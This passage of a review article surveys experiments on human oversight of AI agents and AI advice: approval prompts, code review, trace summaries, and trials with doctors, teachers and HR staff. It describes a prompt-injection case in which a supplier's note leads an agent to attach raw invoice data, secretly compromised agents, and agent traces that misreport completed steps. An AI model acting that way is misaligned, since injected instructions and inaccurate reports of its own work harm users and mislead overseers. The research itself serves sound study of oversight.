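These players chose to take part, and the time limit pushed them to hurry. According to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a few also submitted fake scores. The overall miss rate is therefore weak evidence about programmers at work. The differences between commands are more informative, because players faced all the commands under the same conditions.

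Hossain and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which an action looks harmless unless the overseer knows what happened earlier. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only the next action gives the overseer no reason to refuse.

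Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts. The second prompt added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but also combined them to state the consequence, such as that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time per request |
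|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

False alarms rose along with catches, so part of the improvement came from greater caution. Between the first prompt and the fourth, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. If the first group had become as cautious as the fourth without getting better at telling requests apart, it would have caught about 67% of the harmful requests and refused about 21% of the harmless ones. The fourth group caught about nine percentage points more of the harmful requests than that and refused about seven points fewer of the harmless ones, so the better prompt also helped people discriminate.

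It is less certain that stating the consequence works better than showing a log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that stating the consequence reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with showing a log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

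The extra information also takes time to read. At these speeds, 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and more than nine hours with the consequence statement. A statement could mislead people if the software that writes it makes a mistake. Hossain and colleagues did not test how volunteers would respond to a wrong statement, and propose this as the next experiment.

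The software that gathers this evidence can also block actions without asking anyone. In separate tests on scripted cases, it caught 107 of 120 harmful actions and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless ones. When the researchers left gaps in the logs, its catch rate for harms that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

### Would fewer prompts help?

Yan's experiment gives little support for the idea that people review an agent's actions more carefully when they see fewer prompts. People asked to approve every action saw 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, while the group with an AI reviewer saw ten prompts and blocked 53.9%. However, the session took only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to become habituated to the prompts and stop reading them. Fewer prompts might make more difference over a working day.

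A third group of 35 people set rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data), they chose whether the assistant could always act, must ask first or must never act. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

These people mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

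Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. People in that group also saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". The gap between the rules group and the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rules group and the AI-reviewer group did not.

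Users may not have considered some of their approvals mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who had to review each action, 30 allowed the call, while only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the call would raise this group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so their answers don't show which arrangement protected them best.

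### Watching an agent work

An approval prompt at least makes the overseer decide, but people who watch or work alongside an agent must first notice that there is something to decide. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led the agent to favour a particular job candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

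Only 8.6% of people reported anything odd, by answering "yes" or "unsure", when their only warning was a notice at the start. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious.

The ranking of the three warnings is tentative. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also relied on what participants said afterwards, and the earlier research on pilots showed that such memories can be unreliable. The participants' answers do not show whether those who sensed a problem acted on it.

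*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined both what people notice when watching an agent and what they do. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a ticked box that shares personal data unless the user unticks it. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. Letting a recording play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping it counted as objecting.

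People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they watched the agent, on a simple average across the 16 patterns. According to the paper's text, watching helped with 14 patterns, but the results table shows an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person could shift a rate by nine percentage points.

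Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. When the researchers had tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, people mostly had to leave it alone on the first 11 tasks and make the decision themselves on the other five. They avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on the first 11 and 54% of the time on the other five. Without the agent, they avoided it 33% of the time on those five.

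People often protected themselves by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This worked well in the experiment, but every website contained a trap, so Tang and colleagues could not measure how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

Watching also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. The difference is small for a group of 22, but the interviews help explain it. Four participants had looked only at the item the agent selected, and two had checked only the browser tab it opened.

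The screen made this worse by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One accepted the rubbish bags the agent picked, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

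## Experiments on reviewing an agent's finished work

People who review finished work usually have more time than people who answer approval prompts, and they can often run the result to see what it does. But they have more to check, with no guidance on where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well programmers review code that an agent has just written for them.

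Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Six participants rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up what each member of a club owes. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of ready-made checks before they could hand it in, and participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

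The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Of the six tasks, two had correct code, two had code with a silent defect, and two had code that failed the checks, with a comment pointing out the fault. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one of each kind per round, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversight:

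- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running the code on new inputs.
- Effective oversight is whether people found and fixed the seeded defect.

### Where the reviews failed

One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. People fixed the defect in 28 of them, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers then used logs, messages and video to work out how far each review had got.

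In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required test. In 40, they checked something relevant to that task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total on the screen. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for example by reading and editing the code directly.

The other 43 reviews failed at different stages:

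| Where the review stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The person did only generic checks | 23 |
| The person checked a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures (67%), people had not tested anything specific to the task. When they had evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it 74% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in deciding what to test. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers did any checking of their own would get a rate of 92%, which could falsely reassure it.

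### Why a generic check misses the refund

In the billing task, someone could check the code and still learn nothing about the defect. The function was supposed to count approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The agent's version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too.

If a member pays $50 and later gets it back, the total should be zero, but the faulty function returns $50. A reviewer who tries an approved charge and a cancelled one will see the right total, because the function handles cancellations properly. That test checks a real requirement but can't expose this defect. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code, may not expose it either. The reviewer has to enter a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

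Only some participants looked for gaps of this kind. On one task, a participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this, and saw the code fail. Another ran the supplied tests and the required checks and, when both passed, assumed the solution was correct. A third mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. An agent can write useful tests, but the reviewer still needs to know which requirements those tests leave out.

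The refund defect was the easiest to catch, and nine of 12 people fixed it. The hardest was in a function meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room. It also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began, and only one of 12 people fixed that. Catch rates for the other four defects ranged from 25% to 50%. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it doesn't estimate how many defects programmers catch in general. The paper also doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

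Skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were very small. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### Did feedback and visible failures make people more careful?

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35). They went beyond the required test about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases). But when they produced evidence that revealed a defect, they recognised the defect more often in the second round (19 of 20 cases) than in the first (11 of 15).

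The feedback between rounds may have caused the improvement, but everyone received it, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Each participant also got the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had failed had reason to suspect the fifth. One participant said the feedback suggested that there "might be a trap in the questions". Programmers rarely get such a strong hint at work, so the first-round figure may be closer to what happens there.

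A visible failure might also make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, people fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert and that the alertness faded after a single success.

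They call this evidence suggestive, and it is weak. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Also, people whose silent defect came before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If alertness had only worn off, the six people should have fallen back to about that rate, not to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the drop.

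### Confidence, time, gaze and heart rate as measures

Companies can't seed defects in everything their reviewers see, so an easier way to recognise a poor review would be useful. Asking reviewers how confident they are does not work well. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Average confidence was 4.5 on the billing task and 4.1 on the timetable task, although the catch rates were 75% and 8%. Seeing their first-round results barely changed people's confidence in the second round.

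People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager could not use the ratings to rank reviewers, though a rating well below someone's usual level might be a reason to check that work again.

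The time people spent on a task was more clearly related to whether they caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference in time spent looking for it was probably smaller.

An experiment without any repair work gives a better idea of how review time differs between caught and missed errors. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 programmers judge whether short pieces of AI-written code were correct. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an error and 97 seconds when they missed one. When the code was correct, their times hardly differed between right and wrong answers. Very quick approvals may therefore be a warning sign, but a slow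 review can still be wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they caught the silent defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent those pauses reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, so a tool that measured attention by counting keystrokes could penalise the better reviews.

Careful checking can also be stressful and tiring. The CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 60 people did three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance or none. AI assistance made the work faster and more accurate. The researchers combined failures, pauses, rewriting, switching and the time before the code first ran into an index of "verification load", which partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue over the tasks. Pauses can therefore be a sign of careful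 review and also contribute to the fatigue it causes.

Eye tracking was less helpful than time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* wore glasses that recorded their gaze. Across the whole group, people who caught a silent defect made 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) a minute, compared with 167 for people who missed it. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they caught it. The group result probably reflected differences between people, so a monitoring tool based on it could interpret a change in one person's attention backwards.

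Gaze can still show what attracts attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review code written entirely by people, but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at the code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. However, the distance their eyes jumped between fixations did not change, which suggests they scanned it no more closely. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them, so the extra looking is evidence of behavioural oversight but not of effective oversight.

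Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish people who caught silent defects from people who missed them, or correct code from faulty code. Dissanayake and colleagues averaged these measures over whole tasks, which may have hidden brief changes. The measures mainly declined gradually over the session, probably because people got used to the laboratory.

Other physical measures can detect effort that people don't notice. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read code with and without a chatbot's help while a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds. They pressed a button whenever they felt it. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, a sign of greater mental load, but they rated their workload the same. Their understanding of the code was no better, though most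 scores were already near the maximum. The reaction-time test did not measure whether students would have caught an error.

### Checking an answer through the agent's log

A reviewer can test a function by running it, but an answer an agent researched on the web is harder to check. The reviewer has to redo the research or rely on the trace, the agent's log of its reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

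In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could check the standard trace, which contained text descriptions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price of a child's pass and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed the estimate, and none of those three reached the right answer.

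Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Reading it did not always help, because the trace could be wrong. One participant who wanted a pizza and two side dishes believed the trace when it listed all three items as added, but the shopping cart contained only two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries, with links to supporting screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. With each type of summary, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

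| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have led because its tasks were easier. Participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's process was much like the one they would have followed.

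An agent can follow a sensible process and still carry out one step badly. For example, an agent asked to find a hike that families recommend might open the reviews for each trail but fail to check whether any reviewer had brought a child. A flowchart with a step labelled "read reviews" would not show that failure. In Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case, a box labelled "calculate average speed" would likewise not have shown that the agent had used only one fly.

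### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot.

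Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of just two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages also make it possible to work out how many wrong and right answers people rejected:

| | Standard interface | New interface |
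|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new interface did not raise the catch rate. People rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. They rejected wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few cases the true effect could be zero.

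The change in confidence may be more harmful than the averages suggest. With the standard interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful sign that an answer needed another look. With the new interface, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface than with the standard one, but this difference was only just distinguishable from chance, and a larger study would need to confirm it.

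One likely reason the ticks did not help is that they were based on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the trace even where it was mistaken, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside that requirement. The interface made the agent's claims easier to find but did not check them independently, so a reviewer could become faster and more confident while repeating the agent's mistake.

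Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Like the generic checks in the billing task, these checks could pass without testing the part that was wrong. Some errors did not appear in the trace. One participant said they could confirm individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

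The experiment may also have hidden some benefit of the new interface. Participants could use a web browser with both interfaces, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. The new interface might help more when people rely only on what it shows them, but its ticks might also mislead them more. The researchers wrote the summaries for this experiment, and an AI system writing them could introduce its own mistakes.

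### Reviewing a short rule instead of the whole program

Some researchers propose making review easier by giving people less to read. An AI system can write an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. A programmer could check the rule and let the computer test the program against it, but this works only if people can tell when the rule is wrong.

Kaufman and Murali tested this with their 86 programmers, two-thirds of whom were professionals. Each person saw ten functions, each with an assertion, and half of the assertions were wrong. People accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, roughly the same as for Ben, the weaker of the two imaginary overseers. The programmers' confidence was about four out of five whether they were right or wrong.

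One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. If the first list contained the number 1 twice and the second contained it once, the function would correctly return a single 1. The wrong assertion required two 1s. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Adding a plain-English explanation did not improve people's judgements, even when the explanation was exact. Explanations that left out part of the rule led to lower accuracy than exact ones. They also made people more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 out of five, compared with 3.99). Like the green ticks, explanations could reassure reviewers without helping them find the error.

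Unlike in *Looks Fine to Me*, more experienced programmers did no better. The two tests required different skills, and the earlier result came from small groups, so neither study settles how much experience helps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both older models, wrote the assertions. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be easier to spot.

Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more people to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where people decided an assertion was wrong, they tried a counterexample. But in 14 of those 18, they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. Reviewers who work this way will often miss a silent defect, because they try a counterexample only after something has made them suspicious. A reviewer of the billing function would need to try a refund even when the code looked fine.

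## Randomised trials with professionals who receive AI advice

A reviewer who misses an error in an agent's work may never have seen the evidence, or may have seen it and believed the agent anyway. These explanations are hard to separate in experiments on finished code. Randomised trials of AI advice make this easier, because researchers can give professionals the same case and change only the advice or its label. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely reason. An agent that reports "all tests pass" gives this kind of advice to a programmer deciding whether to merge.

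These trials are good evidence about whether professionals follow a wrong recommendation, but they only weakly indicate whether professionals would notice an agent's mistake during a long task. Participants make one judgement at a time, usually about a written case, and nothing happens until they decide. An agent acts as it works, so an early mistake can affect many later steps and the evidence its overseer later sees.

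### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 received error-free recommendations. Three physicians scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

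In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and doctors who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7, roughly the range of effects that fit the data). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with partly wrong advice.

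These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the planted errors. Also, only three of the six cases in the flawed group contained an error. If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the raw gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points on the three with errors.

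No group worked without advice, so the gap between doctors given correct advice and doctors given wrong advice does not measure automation bias as a difference from unaided work. Correct advice presumably helped the comparison group. Wrong advice may have pushed the other doctors well below their normal standard, or it may just have failed to raise them above it.

The trial also provides little evidence about the value of the course because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on doctors and AI. Wrong advice can mislead trained doctors, but they might have done even worse without the training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI support when they also receive training in AI literacy.

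### A warning light from three other models

Training happens weeks or months before a decision, but a warning can appear alongside the AI's recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases for every doctor.

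One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true effect could therefore be so small that it barely justifies showing the information, or about as large as the harm in the first trial.

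The researchers tested both cues together, so the result does not show which one worked. The traffic light is the more likely explanation, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and cannot show which ones are wrong. Similarly, printing "Verify" beside every instruction did not help Skitka's students. The green ticks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested varied from item to item, but they repeated the agent's own account, whereas the traffic light added an outside judgement.

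The warnings might fail in practice because models that have learned from similar data may make some of the same mistakes, and the light could then be green beside a wrong answer. In the trial, the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to repeat them. We also can't tell from a single overall score whether the warnings made doctors better at telling good advice from bad, or more suspicious of all of it.

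Explaining the AI's reasoning has worked less well as a remedy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw a systematically biased AI model's predictions, and 63.9% when they also saw its explanations. The increase was not statistically significant.

### The same wrong grade under two labels

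People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. To measure the effect of the AI label, a trial has to keep the wrong advice the same and vary its stated source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system". A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then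 gave their own grade.

The table shows how far the teachers' final grades were from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Error in the grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

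When grades were too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger, which is an adjusted estimate. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When grades were too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The evidence for a real asymmetry comes from a combined analysis, in which the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient errors by a statistically significant amount.

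The grade's supposed source mattered less than the error itself. Even when the grade was attributed to a colleague and the checklist revealed the answer, teachers remained 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade. They were further off with lenient errors than with harsh ones regardless of the supposed source, so the results give no reason to think teachers are good at correcting an AI's overly lenient grades.

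Goulas and colleagues argue that harshness makes an AI more persuasive because people take strictness as a sign of competence. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because they asked about the grader's ability only after teachers had given their grade, and the paper is not quite consistent about the answers. One passage says that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, but the statistical analysis of the harsh scenario treats the AI label as raising perceived ability.

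The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents this as one of the most striking findings. The claim is more qualified in the paper itself because the intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so it would be premature to choose overseers by age.

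This test was unusual because the checklist showed teachers the fault and they only had to act on it, whereas a programmer reviewing an agent's code has to find the fault first. The trial therefore comes close to isolating the strong form of automation bias, in which people have the evidence and defer anyway. However, it was a survey with little at stake, since each completed response only earned a charity €0.50, and some teachers may have barely read the checklist.

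### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Bias is harder to catch than a wrong grade because no single decision has to look wrong. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, to test whether they would stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

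The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

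Participants mostly relied on their own judgement. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either AI than they did by making their own choices, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

Yet the biased advice still affected the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but the shift in gender preference suggests that the two can occur together. People may reject most of an AI's advice and still take on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions,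 and even a high override rate would not reveal this.

Participants were paid for picking applicants who performed well, but not for treating applicants equally. The generic AI's predictions were more accurate than the fair AI's, so anyone who corrected the bias risked losing income. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what overseers could do if their employer asked them to stop discrimination, though it may be realistic for workplaces where the employer doesn't ask. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

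### Doctors who gave an accurate tool too little weight

Trials that score only planted errors cannot reveal algorithm aversion. To detect it, researchers have to give people advice that deserves to be followed.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, studied 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. The doctors read six patient cases and judged how likely a bacterial urinary tract infection was in each, then judged again after seeing a positive or negative test result. For about half of the doctors, the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers told both groups that 80% of patients with an infection would test positive and 60% of patients without one would test negative.

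Those two figures determine how far a doctor should change their mind. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 80% ÷ 40%, or 2. A negative result multiplies them by 20% ÷ 60%, or one-third. A doctor who starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, should move to 67% after a positive result or 25% after a negative one. The researchers' estimates of how strongly doctors responded can be used to calculate where the average doctor in each group would have ended up.

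| Starting from 50% | Correct answer | Doctors with the dipstick | Doctors with the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, they changed their estimates by an average of 7.6 percentage points (41%) less, and most of the shortfall came after negative results. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop the prescription after a negative result if that result came from the AI.

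The average combines two kinds of response. About 34% of doctors in the AI group barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The rest responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but even they gave negative AI results too little weight. Doctors who ignored the tool often wrote that they did not trust it or could not see how it worked. Their prescribing records were no better or worse than other doctors'.

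The doctors' caution may be reasonable. The tool's stated accuracy was true by definition in the experiment, but in a hospital someone has to verify it. Sánchez says hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program for predicting sepsis before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors who have heard such stories might discount an accuracy figure in a survey.

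Doctors also counted the same evidence twice, which is harder to defend. In a second round, Huang and colleagues showed doctors an AI result together with a dipstick result, and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing new. Those doctors changed their estimates about as much as doctors for whom the results were independent. After a positive AI result, adding the redundant positive dipstick nearly doubled prescriptions, from a low starting level. An overseer could easily make the same mistake by reading an agent's report and then counting the test log it was based on as separate confirmation.

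In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The economists concluded that it would usually be better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI, as in the later fact-checking experiment, unless these mistakes could be corrected.

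### How radiologists gained in Sweden

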